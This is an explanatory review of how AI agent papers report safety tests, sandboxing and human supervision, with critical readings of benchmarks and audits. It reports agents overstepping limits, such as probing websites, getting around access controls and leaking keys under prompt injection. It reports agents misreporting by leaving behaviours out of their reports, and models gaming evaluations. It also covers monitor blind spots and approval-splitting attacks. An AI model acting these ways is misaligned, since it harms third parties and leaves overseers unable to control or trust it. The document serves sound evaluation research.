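# How agent capability papers report safety testing and supervision

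## Agent papers and the claims they make about safety

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account. For example, an agent with a browser and a stored card number can buy a plane ticket, rather than just answer a question about flights as a chatbot can. Agent capability papers are papers and technical reports whose main result is an agent's performance. They may introduce a new agent, a new way of training one, or a new benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted more than twice as many papers mentioning "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined.

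Many of these papers report in a sentence or two that the authors tested the agent for safety, that people watched it, that it ran in a sandbox, or that it never touched a real website. These statements matter more than they would in a paper about a language model taking an exam, because the exam produces only text in a file.

### How a harness turns text into action

A language model on its own produces text. The harness, or scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, permissions, memory and logging, and so turns its output into actions. It works as a loop, which InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns either a reply or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the call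 and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the model returns a final reply or the harness reaches a limit.

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) lists four necessary parts of a harness: the loop, the tools, some management of what enters the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A file system that blocks deletions would count as such a control, but a line in the prompt telling the model not to delete files would not, because it works only if the model follows it.

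The word "harness" has a second meaning that can mislead readers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness from the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks, records the steps and grades the results. The guide also separates the trace, which is the record of a run's observations, tool calls and outputs, from the outcome. An agent may end its trace by reporting that it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. Anthropic says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the agent harness and the model together, so a safety result for the model alone does not carry over to an agent built from it.

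### Harm during the research

An agent can do damage while researchers are still testing it. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) describe a trial run in their own laboratory in which nobody attacked the agent or asked it for anything harmful. They asked it to read a text file on a researcher's website and simulated a 404 (page not found) error. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in a harness called Magentic-One, wrote a script to guess other addresses on the site, searched the web until search engines temporarily blocked it, found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One file held an AI safety benchmark that includes requests for bioweapon instructions. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account used for the trial, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

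The study that followed suggests that this was not an isolated case. Of 2,000 runs with simulated errors, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one behaviour that the graders rated medium or high in severity, such as probing websites or getting around access controls. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports, so a supervisor who reads only the reports would miss that half. The 65% rate applies only to runs that hit an obstacle. In 406 successful runs without errors, the same grading method found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. Behaviour also varied with the harness. When four harnesses ran the same tasks with the same GPT-5 model, Codex accounted for 94 of 110 false or unsupported claims, and Magentic-One for 30 of 66 privilege escalations.

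### Where results appear, and who reads them first

Capability results appear in several kinds of document, and the checks before publication vary considerably. For a conference paper, volunteer reviewers read the manuscript and any code the authors attach, and the authors answer their objections. Reviewers do not watch the experiments, but they can prompt authors to provide more safety information. Jha and colleagues, for example, audited every outbound network connection in their meltdown traces after their reviewers prompted them to. They found that the agents had mostly visited GitHub, Bing and Archive.org and had contacted no third party without authorisation.

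A preprint is a paper that its authors post themselves, usually on the server arXiv, before or instead of peer review. Volunteer moderators screen arXiv submissions but do not referee them, and on a typical day a moderator may screen ten papers in about ten minutes. arXiv now expects surveys and position papers in computer science to be peer reviewed first, but The Decoder reports that this change does not affect ordinary research papers. An agent paper can therefore appear on arXiv without any expert having questioned its safety statement. Many papers exist as both a preprint and a peer-reviewed version, and the two may differ.

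A company technical report does not need outside review; the company that built the agent decides who reads the draft. The same is true of a system card, a longer report in which a developer describes the safety evaluation and safeguards of a released model or product, although outside testers sometimes contribute findings. A benchmark paper may be published in any of these ways. Its safety statement covers only its authors' own runs, not later work by other teams using the same tasks.

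### Five levels of autonomy

How much supervision an agent needs depends partly on how much it does alone. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and grade it by the role left to the user.

| Level and user's role | Division of work | Control the user must have | Examples, June 2025 |
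|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | User plans; agent helps on demand | Invocation or approval before actions | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2, collaborator | Both plan and act | Taking over the work at any point; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator |
| L3, consultant | Agent plans and does most tasks, asking for expertise and preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
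| L4, approver | Agent works alone except at failures and risky steps | Approval requests for consequential actions | Devin, Manus |
| L5, observer | Agent does everything | Emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The scale measures autonomy, which is a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such graded scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for undersea teleoperation. The numbering differs between scales, so "level 3" in a paper means little unless the paper names the scale. For example, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale on which the AI is the consultant at level 2, while the user is the consultant at level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale.

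Automated evaluations usually run without real users, so an agent that asks for approval in its commercial form may have nobody to ask during the benchmark. It then effectively runs at L5, whatever the product's design. "Human oversight" in a capability paper may therefore describe the product, the experiment, or both. Feng and colleagues allow that L5 may be justifiable in a closed environment that keeps the agent's actions from affecting the outside world, so that containment replaces supervision. Readers can judge whether that is adequate only if the paper describes supervision and containment separately.

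### Four claims that are easy to run together

"We tested the agent for safety" means that somebody put the agent in conditions where it could do harm and recorded what happened. How much the result shows depends on those conditions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so an agent that behaves safely in a test may not do so after release.

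"We supervised the agent" means that a person or a separate system watched the agent and could stop or correct it. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise agents, describes its supervision fairly specifically. The researchers sent agents only to their own decoy sites and monitored the agents by hand. In extremely rare cases, an agent left for a third party's site, and the researchers then checked that it was doing no active harm there and stood ready to end the run.

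Containment means technical limits on what the agent can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. The usual method is a sandbox, but the word covers very different arrangements. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), every environment runs with external network access disabled. Jha and colleagues used Docker containers, which give a program its own isolated file system, to host copies of researchers' home pages, but they left the rest of the internet open because they could not copy all of it.

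The last claim concerns whether the agent acted on real websites run by third parties. *ClawBench* (2026) used live production sites. Annotators identified the final request in each task that would have an irreversible effect, such as submitting an order, and the harness blocked it. The paper concedes that other browsing may still have side effects. *WebHarbor* (2026) instead rebuilds websites locally, so that bookings and payments change nothing outside the experiment. However, an agent that behaves safely on a copy may not do so on the original site.

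None of these claims implies another. An agent can run in a sealed container with nobody watching, or on a live shopping site with a researcher watching closely, and in either case the researchers may not have tested how it responds to a malicious page.

### Done, disclosed, verifiable

What researchers did, what they disclosed, and what an outsider can verify can easily differ for any safety claim. One team may keep a person at the off-switch throughout but cut the sentence about it to meet a page limit. Another may describe a monitoring rule that its members stopped following after a week. Both teams might intend to be honest, but readers can't tell from either paper what the team actually did.

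Undisclosed safeguards and absent ones need separate labels. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they confirmed an absence. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, an audit of 63 public artifacts, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) likewise separate "unclear" from "absent" and caution that the underlying systems may contain undisclosed controls. A paper's failure to mention a safeguard is therefore not evidence of negligence or a reason to assume the safeguard exists.

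A working scale of five steps, with no official standing, helps to sort the claims. It measures the level of disclosure, meaning how far a reader can check a claim:

- *Not mentioned*: the paper is silent on the point.
- *Mentioned*: the claim appears without details that would let a reader say what it rules out.
- *Specified*: the authors state the arrangement precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
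- *Supported by evidence*: they also supply material, such as traces, configurations or logs, against which a reader can compare the claim.
- *Independently checked*: someone outside the team has examined that claim and reported the result.

The grade applies to a single claim rather than a whole paper, and it does not measure safety, since authors can fully document that they ran an agent without supervision. *Sophia* (2025) places its experiments in a "controlled, offline browser sandbox environment", which rates *mentioned* or slightly above it because "offline" excludes some setups. "Controlled Web environments", the phrase in *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), excludes very little. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) starts with the equally vague "controlled, isolated conditions" but then specifies local web pages, mock files and no real user accounts.

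### One sentence at five levels

Take an invented sentence of the common kind: "All experiments ran in a sandbox under human supervision." It leaves at least these points open:

- Who watched? It could have been an author, a hired annotator or a student with six other windows open.
- When did they watch? Following a run live is different from reading its trace the next morning, and a sample of runs is different from all of them.
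- Could the watcher halt the agent before an action took effect, and did that ever happen?
- Which network addresses could the sandbox reach?
- Which credentials did the agent hold? A sealed file system does nothing to limit a working email password. In one run that Jha and colleagues describe, the agent printed out its whole environment, including the team's own OpenAI key.
- Does "all" include pilot runs? The incident that reached campus security happened while the team was still setting up.

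With invented details, the same claim looks like this at each level.

**Not mentioned.** The paper goes straight from the task list to the scores.

**Mentioned.** "All experiments ran in a sandbox under human supervision."

A paper that specifies its safety measures might say, "We ran 400 trials, including pilots, in containers that could reach only two software repositories. The agent had one key, to a test account with a $50 limit. An author watched 280 trials live and could stop the container at any step. The other 120 ran overnight, unwatched, with a limit of 50 steps."

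The authors add evidence to support their claim: "We publish the container configuration, the network log and the traces of all 400 trials, with the time of each of the seven manual stops."

They add: "A group at another university, with no stake in the results, examined the original logs and tried to reach outside addresses from within the container. Its separate report confirms the network limits. It also finds that two of the seven stops came after the action they were meant to prevent."

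Most of the gain comes at the *specified* step. Once the authors have to give numbers, readers learn that nobody was watching 120 of the trials and that the original sentence was false. The later steps work better for containment than for supervision. An outsider can rebuild a container and test its isolation a year later, but must rely mostly on testimony to establish whether somebody was paying attention on a particular night, unless the harness logged what the watcher saw and did.

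## What counts as a safety test of an agent

A safety test of an agent runs the whole system, including the harness and tools as well as the model, and checks for a specified harm. For example, to test an agent that reads and sends email, testers might plant a message in its inbox telling any AI that reads it to forward the payroll file to an outside address. They ask the agent to summarise the inbox, and then they check the outbox to see whether it forwarded the file.

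Suppose an agent writing a summary reads a planted message telling it to email out a payroll file. A safety test of the agent would check whether it sends the file, but other kinds of evaluation are often used instead. A capability benchmark would score only the summary. A test of the bare model would count it as safe if it refused a chat request to help steal the file. A questionnaire would record only what the model says it would do if it read such a message. An agent could do well on all of these and still send the file.

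### Capability and safety come apart

A capability is something a system would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity is something it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that can explain how to develop bioweapons but declines to.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, measures safety and capability separately by adding "capability twins", tasks that check whether the agent can do the underlying work. In the Codex harness, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol each passed 97.2% of these twins, but the share of attacks that succeeded against them differed by 39.3 percentage points. Capability scores alone would not have shown this difference.

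### Why results for a model need not carry over

A model's written answer and its tool calls are separate outputs, so a model can refuse a request in text and still carry it out. *Mind the GAP* (2026) documents models that do this. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours when people reworded the prompts, although the same model refused the requests in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same mismatch between words and tool calls in seven open-weight models, at an overall rate of 33.6%. These models sometimes made the call before refusing.

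Models sometimes use tools to carry out requests that they refuse in chat. A likely cause is that safety training mostly teaches them to refuse in writing. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), an experiment with 2,304 prompts, models made unsafe tool calls for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. The internal signal behind refusals was weaker in four of the five models when they were choosing an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, so a weak signal can't be the whole explanation. In a small pilot for *Before Retrieval Begins*, training on written refusals did reduce harmful tool calls in some models, though one of them also began to skip legitimate calls.

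The harness also affects results, and so can the environment, which *Boiling the Frog* (2026) counts as part of the system under test. *HarnessRisk* (2026) ran 128 sandboxed workflows on 14 combinations of model and harness, and the models' safety ranking changed substantially from one harness to another. An automated search for safer multi-agent harnesses, cited in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), raised measured safety by 79.4%.

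A score for the bare model can therefore overstate or understate the agent's safety. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) recommends testing both the model and the agent, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a weakness was already in the model or came from the harness.

### Asking a model what it would do

Questionnaires take few resources to run and are easy to grade. One that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise casts the model as a babysitter and asks it to choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping it safe and entertained. The answer is evidence about agents only if a model's answers match its behaviour inside a harness, an assumption they call scaffold-generalization. They see four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting inside a harness that make this assumption doubtful.

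- *Inputs.* A questionnaire might tell a model that its replacement arrives tomorrow, mention that it has access to the company's files, and ask whether it would copy itself. A deployed agent would find the news in an email about a version upgrade, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would point out the opportunity.
- *Outputs.* The questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options. An agent builds its own course of action from small steps, each of which may look harmless.
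- *Interaction.* A questionnaire normally takes one answer, whereas an agent reacts to what its earlier actions brought about.
- *Internal processing.* The harness prompts the model to plan and gives it a memory, and both can change what it decides.

Their best evidence is that models often change their answers when a prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning. If a model makes two different predictions about the same situation, at least one is wrong. They also cite less direct evidence from several studies in which tools and planning prompts raise scores in mathematics or engineering. These results show that a harness changes behaviour, but not that questionnaires mispredict safety. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same situation once as a question and once as a live task.

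Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that the question is still open and that a good questionnaire may be valid for a model that only chats. They also propose validating any safety assessment by applying it to models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave and checking whether it identifies them.

The boundary between a questionnaire and an agent test is unsettled. Some researchers class MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games with moral choices, as a questionnaire, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) counts it among 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour.

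### OpenAgentSafety: real tools in containers

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) has 356 tasks in which an agent can use a working shell, file system, Python interpreter, browser and messaging system. The agent runs in a container with local copies of a file-sharing site, a code host and an issue tracker, while simulated colleagues and customers send it messages. In some tasks, the user or a colleague wants something harmful. In others, nobody intends harm, but the agent can cause it by working carelessly. In one such task, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a codebase to finish the job.

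After each run, a script checks the final state of the files and websites, and GPT-4.1 reviews the trace to catch harmful attempts that failed. GPT-4.1 judged that the seven models behaved unsafely at rates from 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (o3-mini).

Those percentages count only the runs that reached the risky point. Between 35% and 49% of runs ended earlier, often because the agent could not log in or navigate a site. Over all 356 tasks, the rates for the same two models are roughly 30% and 41%. Either denominator is valid, but a reader who doesn't know which one a paper used could badly misread the result.

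The measured rate of unsafe behavior depends as much on the grader. The script found unsafe outcomes in 32% of o3-mini's runs and 49% of Claude Sonnet 4's, but GPT-4.1, as grader, rated o3-mini the less safe of the two. Two human experts read 100 of GPT-4o's traces and judged 71.7% of them unsafe, while GPT-4.1 judged 35.9% unsafe. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their published rates as lower bounds.

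Refusing malicious users was a poor predictor of careful behavior with well-meaning ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks with a malicious user and 85.7% of tasks with a well-meaning user.

### SafeArena: harmful tasks with harmless twins

In *SafeArena*, Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate misuse of web agents. They wrote 250 harmful tasks for four self-hosted websites, including a forum and a shop, and paired each with a harmless task that requires similar skills. They sort an agent's response to a harmful task into four levels: it refuses at once, refuses partway, tries and fails, or succeeds.

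An incompetent agent looks safe on many safety tests. Pairing each harmful task with a harmless twin solves this problem. The normalised safety score is the percentage of the harmless tasks an agent completed for which it did not complete the harmful twin. Qwen-2-VL-72B scored worst, at 21.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best, at 55%, which means it still completed the harmful twin of 45% of the harmless tasks it could do. A person given three attempts at each of 49 tasks that Claude had refused got it to comply on all 49.

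The paper also shows how easily a headline figure can be reported without its denominator. The abstract says GPT-4o completed 34.7% of harmful requests, while the conclusion says 22.8%. The lower figure is exactly 57 of 250 tasks. The higher one probably covers only the 150 harmful tasks that people wrote without a model's help, since it matches 52 of 150 but no whole number of tasks out of 250.

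Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so their rates say little about current agents. The designs have aged better.

### How far the benchmarks agree

Li and colleagues classified 40 agent safety benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026. They coded 34 as sandboxed, four as containerised (real tools in isolated containers) and one as live. In 26 benchmarks, the agent has only a fixed set of tools. Of the 40, 24 measure unsafe behaviour but not useful work, so an agent that refused everything would score perfectly on them.

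They then ranked twelve models on four of the benchmarks. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both measure prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that the agent reads while working. ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical order. Random rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo.

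Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because refusing to help a criminal and ignoring a planted instruction are different skills. InjecAgent also barely separated the models, since ten of the twelve scored zero on it. It is harder to explain why GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed essentially every injected instruction in AgentDojo but none of 50 in InjecAgent, when both benchmarks cover the same risk. Li and colleagues believe the AgentDojo result is real, partly because the rankings were stable across most of its simulated workplaces. But a scoring error common to all the workplaces would produce equally stable rankings, so the traces are worth rechecking.

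Either way, "the agent passed a safety benchmark" means very little until the paper names the benchmark and the harm it covers.

### Magentic-UI's own safety test

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few papers above that introduce an agent for people to use. The agent, a Microsoft research prototype adapted from Magentic-One, browses the web, runs code and handles files, and asks its user to approve plans and risky actions. Alongside capability scores and a user study, the paper reports a safety test with 24 adversarial scenarios. Four are direct requests for something risky, seven use deceptive websites or pop-ups, twelve use prompt injection, and one is an instruction to the agent to approve its own actions.

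With the default safeguards on, none of the 24 succeeded. The appendix describes what happened in each, and a tally shows where the safety came from:

| What stopped the harm | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The agent made a new plan and waited for the user's approval | 15 |
| The agent went ahead, but the sandbox held nothing sensitive | 4 |
| The agent ignored the injected instructions | 3 |
| The agent left the deceptive site | 1 |
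| The software blocked the address | 1 |

In most of the scenarios, the test ended with a question to the user. The outcome counts as safe if the user would have said no, or if the sandbox would have contained the damage had the user said yes.

The researchers also tested a development version that ran on GPT-4o with the safeguards disabled. Attacks using deceptive websites still failed, but prompt injection worked. The agent gave away private login keys, created a new access key for a GitHub account, searched email for one-time codes and approved its own actions through its own interface.

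This comparison is the most useful part of the test because, without it, a reader could not rule out that the scenarios were harmless to begin with. It is evidence that the safeguards help against injection. The deceptive website attacks failed even without safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show whether the safeguards help against them. The paper does not report the unprotected agent's failure rate or the number of runs per scenario. The team varied the injected text to find versions that worked on the unprotected agent, but does not report doing the same for the protected one.

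The team ran its automated capability benchmarks in yet another configuration, with no user for the agent to ask for approval. The safety result therefore does not apply to the agent that scored 82.2% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites.

### What zero failures prove

Zero failures in 24 trials does not mean a failure rate of zero. Suppose the agent fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, so one solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and gets

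p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

| Trials, all without failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 117,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

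Magentic-UI had no failures in 24 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate as high as one in nine. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 24 trials cannot show that. Even 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with up to about 3,000 failures in a million runs, which matters for a product with many users. Li and colleagues report these upper limits beside their scores. For zero failures in 50 trials they give 7%, slightly above the figure in the table because they use a two-sided interval.

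The formula assumes that trials are independent, but trials in agent tests rarely are. Seven of the 24 Magentic-UI scenarios try to obtain the same kind of login key. If a single safeguard stops all seven, they are closer to one trial than seven. Similarly, the 356 tasks in OpenAgentSafety are variations on 80 originals. Repeating scenarios creates the same problem. If 1,000 clean runs consist of 50 scenarios run 20 times each, and the scenario fully determines the outcome, the repeats add no information and the bound is 5.8% instead of 0.3%.

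A run that stalls before the agent meets any danger does not test its safety and should not count. If ten of 24 runs stall this way, only 14 count, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 19.3%. A grader that misses half of all failures at random roughly doubles the bound.

Unrepresentative scenarios are a harder problem, because no formula corrects for them. The bound applies only to the population of situations the testers sampled from, and a list that researchers thought up over a few weeks is not a random sample of what an agent will meet. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined what three existing benchmarks leave out. They turned each benchmark's unsafe cases into safety rules, gave the agent those rules, and generated new scenarios with the same tools. More than 20% of the unsafe behaviour they looked for still occurred despite the rules. Their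 generator was designed to find failures, and a language model graded the results, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary use. But it shows that an agent can satisfy every rule a benchmark implies and still fail on a similar case.

Hand-picked scenarios can also exaggerate the danger, since agents face no attacks on most working days. But testing against a list of attacks would have missed the problem that Jha and colleagues ran into, which began with a missing web page.

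### What a paper has to state

Of the 45 benchmarks and related resources that Li and colleagues catalogued, 26 omit something as basic as the number of tasks or tools. A capability paper with a short safety section has less room, but its readers can't interpret the result without these facts:

- the model version, harness, tools, permissions and active safeguards, and whether the same configuration produced the capability scores;
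- the harm that counted as a failure, and whether an unsuccessful attempt counted too;
- where the scenarios came from, and how many are variations on one another;
- the number of runs per scenario, and how many reached the point where harm was possible;
- who or what graded the runs, and how often that grader disagreed with a careful human reader;
- what the user did, or what the testers assumed a user would do, whenever the agent asked for approval;
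- the number of failures, with an upper bound even when the number is zero;
- the failure rate with the safeguards off, and the success rate on ordinary tasks with them on.

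## What papers say about human supervision

Supervising an agent requires the power to stop or correct it, so someone who can only watch its steps is not supervising it. According to *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a reviewer needs to see the relevant evidence, the agent's proposed action and any remaining uncertainty, and needs the authority to pause, reject or resume the work. Papers use the terms "human oversight" and "human in the loop" whether people have all of this or almost none of it.

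### Five forms of supervision

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches (parallel versions of the code) on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Each form of supervision would handle this differently.

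- *Approval before each action.* The agent shows the delete command and waits for a yes. It has also waited for a yes before listing the branches, and before every earlier step.
- *Checkpoints for risky actions only.* The agent lists the branches freely and pauses at the deletion, provided that somebody has classed deletion as risky.
- *Live watching with a stop button.* A person follows the run on a screen, but the agent does not wait for them. The deletion may take a second, so the person has to see it coming.
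- *Review of traces afterwards.* The person finds the deletion in the log. That may help them restore the branches and avoid the next accident, but it is too late to prevent this one.
- *Monitoring by another model.* A second model reads each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. It can act in time, but it may share the agent's mistakes.

Some researchers also count preset limits as human supervision, such as restricting the agent to one folder. These limits are containment, because they work whether or not anyone is watching.

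In practice, people combine different forms of supervision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards. Without further detail, the phrase "with human oversight" in a paper could refer to either practice.

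### Checkpoint placement and independent checking

A checkpoint is useful only if it comes before the step that matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking a human after an irreversible action as notification rather than control. Coding teams usually review an agent's work at the pull request, where the agent proposes merging its changes into the main code. Shi and DiFranzo point out that this is too late if the agent's tests have already called an outside service or exposed a secret.

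Limiting how often an agent asks for human approval is not enough to prevent attacks. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), simulated reviewers grew more likely to approve with each prompt they saw. A policy of asking only about payment amounts and new payees cut the number of prompts, but attacks still succeeded at a rate of 0.31 per session. Most of that, 0.25, came from actions that the policy now allowed without asking. The paper's model of reviewer fatigue is an assumption, so these figures are only illustrative. One attack does not depend on fatigue, because the agent splits a large payment into small ones that don't require approval. Adding a limit on the total cut that attack's success rate from 100% to zero.

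The checker's independence also matters. A checker is more independent if it is separate from the agent or works from different evidence. Anthropic built the monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code, to read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Otherwise the agent's explanations might lead the monitor to a bad decision, or an instruction planted in a tool's output might reach both the agent and the monitor. Adding the hidden material back made the monitor worse at catching agents that had exceeded their instructions. But without that material, the monitor cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

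This monitor missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude accidents that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The monitor is also a Claude model checking a Claude agent, so it may share the agent's blind spots even though it is given different evidence.

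### An audit of 63 public documents

Shi and DiFranzo collected 63 public documents from 2020 onward. Of these, 46 are research papers, and the rest are mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They began with known work on tools, harnesses and agent security, then searched academic databases, official documentation and company engineering pages. They included a document if it described a system that does more than answer a prompt with text, showed at least one mechanism between the model and the outside world, and gave enough detail to classify at least two functions. They searched again to check their coverage and found 917 distinct records, but read only the 15 most promising and added none.

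One primary coder marked each function as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. Using the right words was not enough for "present":

- *Tool mediation* required the document to identify the tools, files or systems through which the agent acts.
- *Traces* required an explicit history of the run. A demonstration of the final output did not count.
- *Checkpoint placement* required a pause, request or review before a consequential action. A general statement about a human in the loop earned only "partial" unless it made clear when the person stepped in and for which actions.
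- *Validator independence* required a checker separate from the agent or working from meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model again did not automatically qualify.
- *Recovery* required a way to undo, compensate for or otherwise repair an outside effect. Retrying a failed task did not count.
- *Contestability* required a route by which a person could challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy.

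| Function | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent | Present in research papers (of 46) | Present in other sources (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 29 | 11 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 | 28 | 9 |
| Checkpoint placement | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Validator independence | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
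| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The rows for checkpoints, validators and recovery add up to 62 because the coder marked one document "not applicable" in each.

Among the research papers, 61% clearly show traces and 11% clearly show where a checkpoint sits. The 40 "partial" codes for checkpoints are perhaps more informative than the six "present" ones. Most of these documents mention some kind of review but leave out when it happens or what triggers it. On the five-step disclosure scale, such a claim counts as mentioned but not specified. The documents also describe dangers more often than responses. Of the 63 documents, 30 clearly distinguish risky actions or conditions from safer ones, but only seven clearly describe how the agent hands a problem to somebody else.

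Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were rich in runtime detail, so the percentages do not estimate how common any feature is among agent papers in general. The entry rule probably also widens the contrast between reporting of outside access and reporting of checkpoints, because documents had to describe the first to be included but not the second. The only clear case of contestability is a general article on designing AI that people can challenge. It does not describe an agent and fits the entry rule awkwardly, and excluding it would reduce the count to zero.

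No second coder independently checked the codes, so the audit has no estimate of how well two coders would agree. This limitation matters most for "partial". If a more lenient coder had upgraded half of the 40 partial codes for checkpoints, the total would be 26 instead of 6, still lower than the 37 for traces. The direction of the result therefore looks more reliable than its size. Because the audit covers only public material, a system with an excellent stop procedure that nobody wrote up would score "unclear".

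### Following one action from permission to complaint

A checklist can give full marks to a system whose safeguards do not connect. An agent might have a checkpoint for deleting files and none for sending messages, or a complaints office that cannot find the action someone is complaining about. Shi and DiFranzo therefore propose an "action-path diagnostic", which follows a single consequential action through seven stages. For an agent that moves an airline passenger to another flight, the questions would be roughly these:

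1. *Permission.* Who asked for the change, which travellers does the request cover, and when does the authority expire?
2. *Action.* Which tool call actually changed the booking?
3. *Trace.* What record links the request, the airline's policy and the change, and who can read it?
4. *Checkpoint.* What makes the agent pause before it gives up the old seat, and who can refuse?
5. *Validation.* Who or what checks the new fare and the travellers' names, using what evidence, and can that checker stop the purchase?
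6. *Recovery.* If the change was a mistake, can someone reverse it or pay compensation, and how soon?
7. *Contestation.* How would another passenger on the same booking find out what happened and get a review?

The documentation should answer these seven questions, but the agent doesn't have to put them to the user as prompts. Searching for flights may need no checkpoint, and the documentation should explain why. The harder an action is to repair, the more checking it needs beforehand. Shi and DiFranzo have not tested the diagnostic on a deployed system, so nobody yet knows whether agents are safer when their documentation answers all seven questions.

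### What companies deploy and what researchers study

Authors may struggle to find evidence to cite that their form of supervision works. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, cites a review as finding that academic papers barely cover the oversight mechanisms companies deploy. The review, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), covers 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Its counts are more mixed than Rashidi's summary suggests.

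| Mechanism | Papers | Production systems (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent may reach | 4 | 16 |
| Approval while the agent runs | 5 | 15 |
| Rules written in advance | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labels on data and tools | 8 | 0 |
| Automatic checks of actions against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

The description "rarely studied" fits runtime approval and limits on reach, but not rules written in advance, which have more papers than any other mechanism. Wang and colleagues call trust labels and automatic intent checks the most heavily studied categories, but their own table contradicts this. Researchers and companies differ on who writes the rules. Four of the rule systems in products let ordinary users write instructions in plain language, while all 13 papers on rules assume that a developer, an administrator, a security expert or a language model writes them.

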